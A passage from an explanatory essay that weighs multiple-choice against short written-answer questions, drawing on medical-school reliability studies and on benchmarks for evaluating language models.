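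An earlier experiment at the same school, *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, gives a cleaner comparison, because students took practice exams in both formats and the researchers compared groups on the format they took first. Reliability was 0.74 for written answers and 0.57 for multiple choice in one course, and 0.87 and 0.83 in the other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the multiple-choice tests would have to be about 2.1 and 1.4 times as long to match the reliability of the written ones. Students answer multiple-choice items faster, so in a fixed time the written format's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, and may disappear in the second course.

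### When distractors are worth keeping

The most practical reason to keep options is that they are easier to mark. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, note that short written answers are hard to use with many candidates because computers can't easily mark them. At the Dutch school, software accepted answers that matched a list, and examiners reviewed the rest. A language model could now do much of that reviewing, but a student who appeals a failed exam may want a better reason for the mark than a model's judgement.

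Exact scoring also helps developers who test a model repeatedly during training. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned four free-answer benchmarks into multiple choice and tested eight small models on them. Evaluation was more than 35 times faster on average, and the models' rankings correlated with their free-answer rankings at 0.67 to 1. Distractors taken at random from other questions worked about as well as plausible ones.

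Hangya and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model gave it, without showing the model the list of options. This is essentially the method with a π of 0.07 in the table, so a format can put models in roughly the right order even when its results are almost no guide to which questions each model can answer. Such a format is good enough for monitoring training, but not for finding out what a model knows.

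Whether options diagnose errors better than written answers depends on the subject. A child who writes 24 for 43 − 27 reveals the same error as one who chooses it, and written answers also turn up 36 and 20, which the options might omit. Options are more useful when the error lies in the reasoning. A student who writes "we can't tell" about the bass in the lake hasn't explained why, but the distractor in that item includes the mistaken reason, so choosing it shows a teacher what to correct.

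When a task is already a choice among fixed alternatives, the test writer doesn't have to invent distractors. Content moderators pick labels from a fixed list, and the questions in one medical benchmark are answered yes, no or maybe based on a study's abstract. Nananukul and Kejriwal left that benchmark out of their free-answer test because hiding the options wouldn't have changed the task. Such tasks are a small part of how people use chatbots. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.
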